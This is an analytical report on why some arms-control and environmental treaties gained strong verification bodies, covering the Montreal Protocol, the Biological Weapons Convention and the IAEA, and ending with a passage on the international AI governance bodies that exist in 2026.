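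The same calculation shows how a treaty can work with weaker penalties. If better measurement raises the chance of detection to 80%, a loss just above 50 is enough to deter the state in the deep treaty. If detection stays at 50% but a fund or a cheap substitute reduces the gain from cheating to 10, a loss just above 20 is enough. Practical help therefore reduces the enforcement a treaty needs, so the two are less opposed than they seem in the debate.

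Downs and his co-authors are persuasive about the early Montreal Protocol. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the first cuts in CFC emissions were consistent with countries following their own interests. But the protocol became much more demanding as the parties moved from halving the use of five CFCs to phasing out nearly a hundred chemicals, and it came to cover countries that could not easily afford the change. It then relied on both money and trade limits.

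Chayes and Chayes explain Russia's CFC problem well, but a lack of capacity cannot explain a forbidden missile programme or Syria's hidden chemical weapons. In those cases a government appears to have broken the rules deliberately, and advice or funding would probably not have helped.

### When the substitutes for a secretariat are missing

If other things can substitute for a large secretariat, oversight should get worse when they are missing. The ozone and missile treaties provide a test, because each has operated both with and without some of these substitutes.

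| Substitute for a large secretariat | What happened with it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement products | Companies gave up CFCs in refrigerators and foam | Chemical makers still use ozone-destroying substances as raw materials |
| Outside measurement | Scientists traced much of the CFC-11 to eastern China | A gap between reported and observed HFC-23 remains unexplained |
| Mutual inspection | Both sides confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles | The two governments never settled their dispute over Russia's cruise missile |
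| Money for compliance | China and India joined the ozone treaty | Both stayed out until the promise of a fund |

The raw materials in the first row are legal under an exemption, because negotiators assumed little would escape. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) reports that emissions of these materials may delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Scientists found the problem, but only the parties can change the exemption.

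HFC-23 is a harder problem. Factories produce this very strong greenhouse gas as an unwanted by-product of making a refrigerant, and destroying it costs money. Campaigners at EIA (2025) were surprised that Argentina, India and Mexico had reported no such emissions, since some gas escapes even from plants with the best equipment. The atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than national reports imply, but there are too few stations to show where all of it comes from.

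In November 2026 the parties encouraged each other to share measurements of HFC-23 voluntarily and asked for more research. They could not agree on how to run new regional monitoring stations. Possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal. The existing network of ground stations that track the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The secretariat's seventeen staff in Nairobi cannot make up for this, and more office staff would not help much either, because the treaty needs instruments near the factories or people with a right to go inside.

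Some dangerous activities have none of the four substitutes. No foreign station could have located Assad's hidden chemical weapons, and his government had no interest in a replacement or a subsidy. The OPCW's inspectors could at least show that his declaration was incomplete, which a small secretariat could not have done. The ban on biological weapons, which some people argue has worked without inspectors, may have required little change from governments if most of them never wanted those weapons.

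## Could the Biological Weapons Convention have had a strong body?

The Soviet government signed the convention in 1972 and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme that anyone has uncovered. Almost thirty years later, negotiators were close to giving the convention an inspectorate when the United States rejected their text. The convention still has only four official posts, and the four explanations account for this in very different ways.

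### A treaty without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because a biological ban looked easier to get. Its draft treaty would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate claims that a state had used biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country that had nuclear weapons.

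The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections, as it did in most arms control talks of the time. In August 1971 it and the United States presented identical drafts that left out Britain's investigation clause. American officials doubted that inspectors could reliably find a biological weapons programme. The United States had already ended its own programme, so it seemed to lose little by making a promise that no one could check.

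The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and originally had no staff. Only Russia has ever taken a suspected breach to the Security Council. In 2022 it asked the Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and it expanded the work soon after signing the treaty. Much of the new research took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. At its peak the whole programme may have employed about 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make some of them resistant to antibiotics.

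In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention, but no international body had the right to visit the city, and scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

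American satellites had photographed many of the buildings but could not show what went on inside. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had been secretly violating the treaty for about fifteen years.

### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically possible. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures, including satellite images, declarations, interviews, audits and the sampling of equipment. It reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone, but that some combinations could help distinguish forbidden from permitted work.

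Biology has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" that nuclear inspectors use. Someone can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample within days, so a missing gram matters as much as a missing kilogram. A plant can also destroy its stock and sterilise its tanks before visitors arrive. The experts therefore looked for features that did not fit a site's stated purpose, such as unusually large fermenters or an aerosol test chamber at a plant that claimed to make vaccines.

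In 1995 a forum called the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under this text, states would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation in The Hague would make roughly a hundred short visits a year, most of them to declared sites picked at random. It could also investigate a suspicious laboratory at short notice if a majority of its executive council agreed.

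This organisation would have had somewhat more than 200 staff and a budget of around $30 million a year (about $53 million at 2024 prices), as estimated at the time. That would have made it roughly half the size of the OPCW. If the United States had paid 22% of the budget, as it does at the OPCW, its share would have been less than $7 million a year.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the ambassador who would argue for Bustani's removal from the OPCW the next spring, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued mainly that it would do little to catch cheats, would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk, and could weaken export controls.

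A calculation with invented numbers illustrates his point about cheats. Suppose states declare 1,000 sites and inspectors visit 100 a year, so each site has a 10% chance of a visit. If inspectors notice something wrong on 30% of visits to a site doing banned work, the chance of exposure is 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years. A government could lower that chance by moving the work to an undeclared site.

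Supporters of the protocol replied that hiding a site would become a breach. If a defector revealed a large undeclared laboratory, other states could accuse its owner without first proving what it was for. The treaty as it stands allows a state to own such a laboratory without telling anyone.

The American complaints that visits would find too little and that they would reveal too much can both be true. A drug company may have spent years improving a strain of bacteria, and a competitor with a sample could copy it, though the same sample might not show whether the plant had ever made a weapon. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between access and secrecy.

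PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. It would accept only investigations of a specific suspicion, and only after a large majority of states had approved them. Drug companies worried about their trade secrets and the publicity that might follow even a harmless visit. Chemical manufacturers had stood to lose exports if their country stayed out of the chemical treaty, but drug companies had no such reason to want the protocol.

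The government had secrets of its own. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and had built a small plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials considered both projects defensive and legal. The plant also supported their argument about detection, because its builders had bought the parts without attracting attention.

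About fifty states had spoken in favour of the text that week, though China, Iran and several others still objected to parts of it. The consensus rule meant that the talks could not go on without the United States. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), some delegates wanted to continue anyway and could have done so without that rule. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

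In 1997 a group of governments negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the usual disarmament talks, which required consensus, and without the United States, Russia or China. Few governments wanted to do the same for biological inspections, because an inspectorate that could not visit the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry, would have had an obvious gap.

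### What visits to laboratories had shown

By 2001 governments had some experience of biological inspections, and it was more encouraging than the American argument suggested. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms, but the visitors saw chambers apparently designed for explosive tests and heard a scientist mention work on smallpox. They left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

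They had a large advantage, though, because Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for. An inspector choosing sites at random from a list would probably have done much worse. Their findings also did not make the Soviet government admit anything.

Soviet experts visited American sites that December, including Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head. Alibek had long believed that the United States was secretly making biological weapons too, but he found derelict production buildings and no sign of a current programme. The visit changed his mind, and he emigrated to the United States the next year. Inspections might therefore have helped by reassuring the Soviet side as well as exposing its programme.

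In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits. British and American teams went to civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams went to sites in the other two countries, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. American drug companies disliked the experience. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s without reaching Russia's military laboratories, which remain closed to foreign inspectors.

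UN inspectors had their greatest success in Iraq. They found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria, in 1988 alone. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and the government could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. This shows that a kind of material accounting can work in biology, at least for a large programme that has to import its supplies. But no state would volunteer for inspections like these, in which inspectors could go almost anywhere, for years, in a country under sanctions.

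Governments including Britain, Canada, Brazil and Australia also held trial visits at their own vaccine plants and laboratories. The visitors usually confirmed what a site did without learning its commercial secrets, because the hosts could cover equipment or withhold samples. According to Hart in *Biological arms control*, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ran similar exercises in 2015. The trials are good evidence that visits need not expose trade secrets. They do little to show that visits would catch violations, because almost all of these sites had nothing to hide.

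### A unit of three people

After 2001 the parties fell back on short annual meetings. The Implementation Support Unit opened in August 2007 with three full-time staff (South Africa, *Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit*, 2011). The BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) published an estimate that a unit with five staff would cost $1.18 million for 2012, before overheads. The parties kept the unit at three staff and added a fourth post only in 2022.

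The table gives the convention's yearly costs in cash terms. The figure for 2024 is the budget, and the earlier ones come from Hart.

| Year | Cost per year | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $2.93M | Negotiating the protocol |
| 2003–05 | $0.54M | Annual meetings, with no permanent unit |
| 2007–10 | $0.72M | Annual meetings and the new unit |
| 2012–15 | $1.94M | Annual meetings and the unit |
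| 2017 | $1.11M | One annual meeting and the unit |
| 2024 | $2.1M | Working group, annual meeting and a unit with four posts |

Negotiating the inspectorate in 2000 therefore cost more than running the whole convention does now. The $2.93 million spent then is about $5.3 million in 2024 prices.

The parties did not pay even the smaller budget in full. In March 2017, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly warned the others that the unit could pay its staff only until the end of April. The convention was short of $379,557, more than a third of its budget for the year, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). Brazil owed 78.6% of the shortfall, about $298,000, and had paid little or nothing in most years since 2001. Another 107 countries owed less than $1,000 each.

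The debts were old, but the UN had become stricter about them. It would no longer renew a contract or hold a meeting until the cash had arrived. Its new accounting system also made it very hard to move money between budget lines, so the unit could have money for interpreters but none for salaries. The unit had no reserve and could not borrow from the UN because it was not part of the core organisation.

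The United States had by then paid $249,491 more than it owed. It and a few other countries filled the gap for a time, as Brookings' *The Biological Weapons Convention at a crossroad* describes. The UN then extended the staff contracts to the end of the year, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*. In 2018 the parties created a working capital fund. The unit's finances have improved since then, although many states still pay late, according to BWPP's *Organizational, institutional and financial aspects* (2023).

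### The working group of 2022

The parties put verification back on their agenda in December 2022, for the first time since 2001. They set up a working group to strengthen the convention, allowed it to consider legally binding measures, and gave it fifteen days of meetings a year. They also asked it to design two permanent mechanisms. One would follow developments in science and advise the parties, and the other would help poorer countries develop peaceful uses of biology.

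Many developing countries care most about the help, while richer ones tend to care more about the scientific advice. Negotiators have linked the two so closely that they reorder paragraphs to make the texts match.

By late 2024 the group's chairman had a plan for a special conference in 2025 to adopt both. Russia blocked it on the second-to-last evening of the session by reading the group's mandate differently from the plan's supporters, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, signed a paper setting out the opposite reading, but under the consensus rule Russia's objection was enough to block the plan.

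Russia has also limited the annual meetings to basic procedure since 2022 because it objects to the rules on how observers take part. CBW Events reported that when Russia did this again in December 2025, about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported it.

American policy has moved back and forth. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration proposed a lean organisation that would cost some €41 million a year, about half as much as the OPCW. Its staff would visit biodefence sites and the most secure laboratories, and the American delegation said the visits would not be voluntary, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). The proposed organisation was close in size to the one the United States had rejected in 2001, and its budget would be some twenty times the convention's present one.

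Kazakhstan has proposed an agency too. Russia said it could support one that reported to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Other delegations wanted it to answer to the convention's members.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. But at the working group the following August, his diplomats questioned language about legally binding verification.

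They also objected to letting anyone except member states pay into a trust fund for the assistance mechanism. Such a restriction would exclude the European Union, one of the convention's main donors, and the Dutch delegation said that the Netherlands would probably not contribute either if the EU could not. India pointed out that the first proposal had been to pay for the fund from assessed contributions, and that delegations had switched to voluntary ones to win consensus. The mechanism would therefore depend on donors' goodwill from the start. Richard Guthrie, an independent analyst who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, describes these arguments in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

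Guthrie thinks the obvious test of the assistance mechanism is whether it attracts new money. If it only redirects grants that donors would have made anyway, it will be "a paper exercise". He noticed that delegates rarely asked how to design it to bring in new money.

By the end of the August 2026 session, the delegations had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report's text, but this figure overstates how close they were to success. Any delegation can withdraw its agreement to a paragraph until all of them accept the whole report, and on the first day of the session several refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The chairman had also postponed some of the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting, and whether the new mechanisms would themselves have to decide by consensus.

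Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

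The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group in a video message that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, and that the convention had no way to verify compliance. Full agreement on the draft would create the two mechanisms and start further talks on verification, but it would not create an inspectorate. A review conference in 2027 would have to approve the results, and the next one is due in 2032.

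### Which explanation fits

The Biological Weapons Convention could have gained a body of a few hundred people in 2001 if the United States had agreed. That body could not have reliably found a hidden weapons programme, because the draft protocol gave its inspectors too little access and no government was offering more.

Power explains much of this. The Soviet Union opposed inspections in 1971, the United States rejected them in 2001, and Russia has obstructed the recent talks. In the first two cases the government had secret work to protect, though no treaty yet banned the development of biological weapons in 1971, and American officials considered their own work in 2001 lawful. Both cases fit the narrower claim that powerful states resist equal inspections of their own secrets. But the United States proposed compulsory visits in 2024, when it was just as powerful as in 2001, so each administration's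 preferences matter too. The consensus rule also gives much weaker states the same veto. Iran, for example, repeatedly reopened old arguments at the working group's session in December 2025.

The difficulty of detecting biological weapons programmes partly explains why the convention has no strong body, but it explains less than the American argument of 2001 implied. Biological programmes are easier to hide than nuclear ones, as fifteen years of Soviet concealment showed. Yet the visits of 1991 and the inspections in Iraq found strong evidence once inspectors had good intelligence and enough access. The United States had also accepted chemical inspections in 1997, although these too can miss determined cheating, as Syria later showed. Poor detection alone cannot explain why it accepted a chemical inspectorate but refused a biological one. The drug industry's opposition and the secrecy of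 biodefence probably explain the different decisions.

Money explains very little about 2001, since a share of less than $7 million would have been trivial for the United States, but it explains the 2017 crisis well. A single middle-income country nearly shut down the unit, apparently through neglect, while the most powerful member was paying more than its share.

Guthrie makes the best argument that a small office may be enough. He writes that people often call the convention weak, but that biological weapons have spread less over the past fifty years than many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. He is right about the outcome, but it is harder to say how much the convention contributed, because most armed forces had little use for weapons that can infect their own troops. The treaty did not stop the governments that wanted them most, including the Soviet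 Union and apartheid South Africa, both members. It may have done more to discourage undecided governments, by making an open programme unthinkable. That would be an achievement for a convention with so few staff, but it depends on few governments wanting to cheat, and Guterres's warning about AI is partly that this could change.

Better trials would settle much of the argument about technology. A government could hide simulated weapons projects in some of its working laboratories, then send in inspectors without telling them which ones. It could run the trial with and without a tip from a pretend defector. Each time, it would measure how many projects the inspectors found, how many innocent sites they accused and how many trade secrets they learned. If the inspectors did well and powerful states still refused inspections, the explanation based on power would look much stronger. If the inspectors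 failed even with good access, the United States would have been right about detection in 2001.

Records of the 2001 American policy review would also help, since they should show whether officials worried more about failing to catch cheats or about exposing their own laboratories. Testing Guthrie's claim would require evidence from countries that considered biological weapons and decided against them. If their archives show that officials cited the treaty, it deserves much of the credit he gives it, but if officials cited only cost and military uselessness, the weapons might have stayed rare without it.

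## What made the nuclear agency grow

The IAEA also began with no inspectors. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, its founders planned for twelve professional safeguards staff, but the first Director General ran into strong opposition when he tried to appoint some of them in 1958. The agency spent its first two decades in a Vienna hotel, and Di Sario repeats a legend that visitors reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. The agency now has about 275 inspectors and spends €171.4 million a year on verification.

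### From uranium bank to inspectorate

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 as a bank for uranium. The United States and the Soviet Union would hand over some of their stocks, and the agency would share them out for electricity, medicine and farming. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, the main aim was to shrink both stocks until neither country had enough for a surprise attack. Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of worldwide inspection.

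By 1957 there was little prospect of any such bank, and the new agency mostly gave technical help, worth $1.7 million in 1959. It first applied safeguards because two governments wanted to get the system started. Canada had in effect donated uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the board voted 16 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to safeguard it.

The agency adopted general inspection rules in 1961, despite Indian and Soviet opposition, but they covered only small reactors. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and the host government could reject any inspector and choose the inspectors' route through the country. Fischer, who worked at the agency from 1957 to 1981, recalls that many governments were shocked by the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced industry. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a very low-powered research reactor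 in Norway.

### Washington and Moscow agree

In June 1963 the Soviet representative voted to extend safeguards to large reactors, and told a startled board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Relations with the United States had improved since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Soviet Union had come to regret helping China towards a bomb. But Fischer thinks the underlying reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. This fits the narrower claim that strong states want strong oversight of others.

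The United States then told countries that bought its reactors and fuel to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Every partner except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and the agency might send someone from a hostile country. But they depended on American supplies, so they gave in. By June 1970 the agency had agreements with 32 states covering 78 reactors and four other plants, up from 11 states and 36 reactors six years earlier.

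The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of a draft that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1967, and it took effect in March 1970. It set a deadline for members without nuclear weapons to negotiate the safeguards it required. A committee open to all the agency's members wrote the rules for these safeguards in eight months. The two superpowers wanted inspectors to have wide access, but West Germany, its neighbours and Japan, which had the most industry to inspect, wanted limits.

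Under the compromise, routine inspections covered only nuclear material at places the state had declared, and inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside each plant. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but for twenty years it never did. West Germany and Japan might not have joined the treaty without these limits, since both refused to ratify it until they knew what inspections would involve. Safeguards under the treaty started in both countries in 1977.

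### What the poorer members got

Developing countries had few nuclear plants and saw little reason to pay for inspecting everyone else's. Many of them had joined the agency for its technical help, and they insisted that this help grow along with inspections. The value of the help rose from $4.2 million in 1970 to $20.9 million in 1980 and $63.5 million in 1995. By 2014, about 131 countries, or 82% of the members, were receiving it, according to Findlay's *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016). Findlay adds that some people doubt how much of the demand reflects real need.

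From 1972, poorer members also paid a reduced share of the safeguards budget, and richer members made up the difference. The agency called this "shielding". It applied to any member whose income per person was less than a third of the average for the ten largest contributors. For example, if safeguards cost €100 million and the poorer members' normal share was €10 million, halving that share would raise the richer members' bill from €90 million to €95 million. The agency would still receive €100 million.

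The formula produced odd results. In 1978 the Soviet Union qualified as a low-income country, and the members soon changed the rules to exclude the ten largest contributors. In 2015 China was the largest beneficiary, saving nearly €1.8 million, while the United States paid about €2 million extra. The members had already agreed to phase out the discount by 2030.

Shielding was nevertheless a cheap way to win support. It saved the poorer members €6.1 million in 2015, less than 2% of the agency's regular budget. Linking safeguards to technical help has probably cost more, because anyone who wants a larger safeguards budget must also find money for that help.

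### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1972. Inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year and found nothing missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent the IAEA back with far greater powers. Its teams could go anywhere without notice, take samples and remove documents.

In June 1991 Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of a site, but the inspectors saw lorries taking away parts of machines that use powerful magnets to enrich uranium. In September another team seized documents about the programme, and Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days when it refused to hand over the documents it still had. By the end of October the inspectors had found three enrichment programmes and conclusive evidence of work on a bomb. Outside estimates put the cost of such an effort in an industrialised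 country at over $10 billion, nearly 60 times the IAEA's regular budget for 1990.

Iraq had done important parts of the work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors already visited. Routine inspections covered only the buildings under safeguards and left out more than 80 others, and a high bank of earth hid much of the site. A larger budget would have paid for more visits to the same few buildings, so the agency's main problem in Iraq was limited access.

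More frequent visits might have mattered in one respect, by giving Iraq less time to build a bomb between inspections. Visits were six months apart, and during the war Iraq planned to take the uranium under safeguards right after one of them and turn it into a single bomb. It never built the bomb, and inspectors later accounted for all the uranium.

### Sampling, information and the Additional Protocol

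Hans Blix, the Director General, told the board in July 1991 that the agency could find hidden programmes if it had information from national intelligence services, a right to visit suspicious sites quickly, and the support of the Security Council.

Environmental sampling was one useful new tool. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves tiny traces on surfaces and in nearby water, and a laboratory can tell from the isotopes in those traces what kind of work produced them. In Iraq, inspectors sampled the main rivers, lakes and canals twice a year. North Korea said in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, and presented less than 100 grams as proof. The agency's analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

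American satellite images also showed two buildings in North Korea that looked like undeclared stores for nuclear waste. Blix demanded a special inspection of them in 1993, and North Korea refused. The Security Council would only "invite" North Korea to comply. The agency had the information and the legal right to visit, but it lacked Blix's third condition, the backing of the Security Council.

Special inspections had proved very confrontational, so the agency wanted wider routine access. A committee drafted the Additional Protocol in 55 meetings, and the board approved it in May 1997. It gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site, and to factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if those factories hold no uranium. States also have to report much more about their nuclear activities and plans. Several European governments objected that the protocol was intrusive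 and would burden countries that had no nuclear weapons.

The Iraqi scandal led to wider powers for the agency, but each state decides whether to accept the protocol that grants them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that 120 of the 189 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, had not brought the protocol into force. That was eight years after the protocol was approved and fourteen years after the scandal. By June 2025 it was in force in about three-quarters of the states with safeguards agreements.

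### Whether money followed

The table gives the safeguards budget at 2003 prices. The conversions are approximate because they use US consumer prices for the early years and euro-area consumer prices for 2026.

| Year | Safeguards budget at 2003 prices | What had happened since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $2.1M | The Soviet Union had begun to support safeguards |
| 1970 | $6.0M | American customers accepted IAEA inspectors |
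| 2003 | $89.3M | Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty; Iraq; the Additional Protocol |
| 2007 (planned) | $108.7M | The members agreed an increase in 2003 |
| 2026 | ≈$114M | More members and facilities; the crisis over Iran |

The budget grew about fifteenfold between 1970 and 2003, but according to GAO it had no real increase in the twenty years before 2004 except for staff salaries. Most of the growth must therefore have come by the mid-1980s, well before anyone discovered the Iraqi programme. The staff of the whole agency also grew fastest in that earlier period, from 1,081 in 1970 to 1,861 in 1984. It reached 2,295 in 1995 and is about 2,500 now.

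The 1991 scandal did not quickly bring the agency more money. The agency cut its 1993 budget by 12% because it expected contributions to fall short. In August 2000, three years after the board approved the Additional Protocol, it could not pay its inspectors' travel expenses, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Warns of Funding Crisis* (2000). The large contributors were still holding the budget to zero real growth.

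New members do not explain the growth well either. The agency had 101 members in 1970 and only 108 in 1980, when the budget was growing fastest. A better explanation is that the large nuclear industries of western Europe and Japan came under the treaty's safeguards. In the 1990s, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and several former Soviet republics brought the agency more work, but no real increase in its budget.

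The great powers agreed with each other in both periods. All five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the board's resolution against Iraq in July 1991, and the United States paid almost 40% of the safeguards budget in 1997, including voluntary contributions, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. So their agreement was probably necessary for the agency to grow, but it was not enough once they had agreed to cap its budget.

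The nuclear industry's slowdown is a partial defence of the cap. Orders for new plants in the West fell sharply in the early 1980s and almost stopped after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The material under safeguards grew only 5%, from about 156,000 tonnes at the end of 1995 to 164,000 tonnes in 2004. But tonnage doesn't measure the search for undeclared activities, which was the main new task after Iraq.

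The increase finally came in July 2003. North Korea had stopped the agency's work there the previous December, inspectors were pressing Iran about its past activities, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. These crises probably helped, but the members still had to bargain. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) sets out a deal in which the regular budget would rise by $25.1 million over four years, including $19.4 million for verification. In return, targets for technical help would take account of the growth in the regular budget, and poorer members would keep their discount for another two to four years. Members in arrears could spread their repayments over ten years instead of five.

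In the IAEA's *Statement to the Board of Governors*, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, called the budget the first in a decade and a half "based on real needs". But it did not start a new period of growth. At constant prices, the verification budget for 2026 is only about 5% above the level planned for 2007.

Different explanations fit different parts of the agency's history. The interests of the two superpowers explain why safeguards spread in the 1960s and 1970s, and nuclear material was easy enough to measure that they could act on those interests through inspections. Budget politics best explains why growth stopped in the 1980s. Even the largest inspectorate needed outside help. Some of its best leads in Iraq and North Korea came from a defector and American satellites, which partly supports the view that a secretariat can leave much of the work to others.

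### What a large budget did not buy in Iran

The agency has spent more on inspecting Iran than on any other country except Japan. The annual cost rose from €3.1 million in 2009 to €12.5 million in 2014, according to Findlay, and the nuclear agreement of 2015 added an estimated €9.2 million a year. Donors were to cover much of this at first.

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors have not been back to the damaged sites since. In February 2026 the agency stopped all inspections in Iran because of renewed fighting. In June it resumed them, but only at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

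Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has said the stockpile could be enough for ten bombs. In June 2026 the agency told its members it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

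The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Inspectors call an unbroken record of the material between visits "continuity of knowledge", and Grossi told the board in June that the agency had lost it at the damaged sites (IAEA, 2026). If inspectors return, they will have to find the uranium and measure it again. If some is missing, they may not be able to tell whether bombs buried it or someone took it away.

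On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China are Iran's allies and can veto any measure. In November Iran still said that monitoring could not go ahead.

The agency was also short of cash in 2026, but this did not cause its problems in Iran. More money would not have made bombed sites safe to visit or persuaded Iran to open them. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors could go anywhere because the country had just lost a war and the Security Council was united. Inspectors in Iran had neither advantage. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, had helped to bomb the sites they were supposed to inspect, even though it badly wanted to know what Iran was doing.

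Grossi argues that any agreement to end the crisis will need the agency to verify it. He is probably right, since neither side is likely to trust the other's account of the uranium. But the two governments would have to reach an agreement first.

### What could be repeated

Some of the conditions that helped the IAEA grow were specific to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union led most of the industrial world, and both already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep other countries from getting them. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and the United States had enough influence over West Germany to help prevent one. In 1966, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept full safeguards if West Germany did the same. Rivals today may also want to stop dangerous technology from spreading, but they may find it harder to get other countries to cooperate.

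American control of nuclear supplies was less specific to the period. Countries accepted inspectors they disliked because they needed reactors and fuel, and a few suppliers of another essential product could set similar terms. This works best early on, because countries have less reason to accept the conditions as more of them learn to make the product themselves.

Governments could copy other steps without a cold war. Canada and Japan started with one reactor. In 1962 the United States let the agency practise inspections on four of its own reactors, which gave inspectors experience before they had to inspect reluctant countries. Technical help and a discount gave poorer countries a reason to support a system that mostly inspected other countries' plants.

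A new body should probably not copy the way the IAEA's budget grew. In the 1970s the agency received more money when it took on new duties, but no rule required this, and the large contributors ended the practice in the 1980s. The founders of a new body could agree at the start that its budget will rise with the number of sites and the amount of checking. This would be easier to agree on before members had to pay for the growth, although a later majority could still change the rule.

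## What exists for AI and what has been proposed

As of December 2026, no international body has the right to inspect an AI company or data centre. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly forum on AI. Several governments run institutes that test AI models, and China has founded an organisation in Shanghai. In November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. None of these has announced assessed contributions of its own.

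### The UN's scientists and forum

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

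The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days, one day less than the biological convention's annual meeting. Geneva hosted the first in July 2026, and New York will host the second in 2027.

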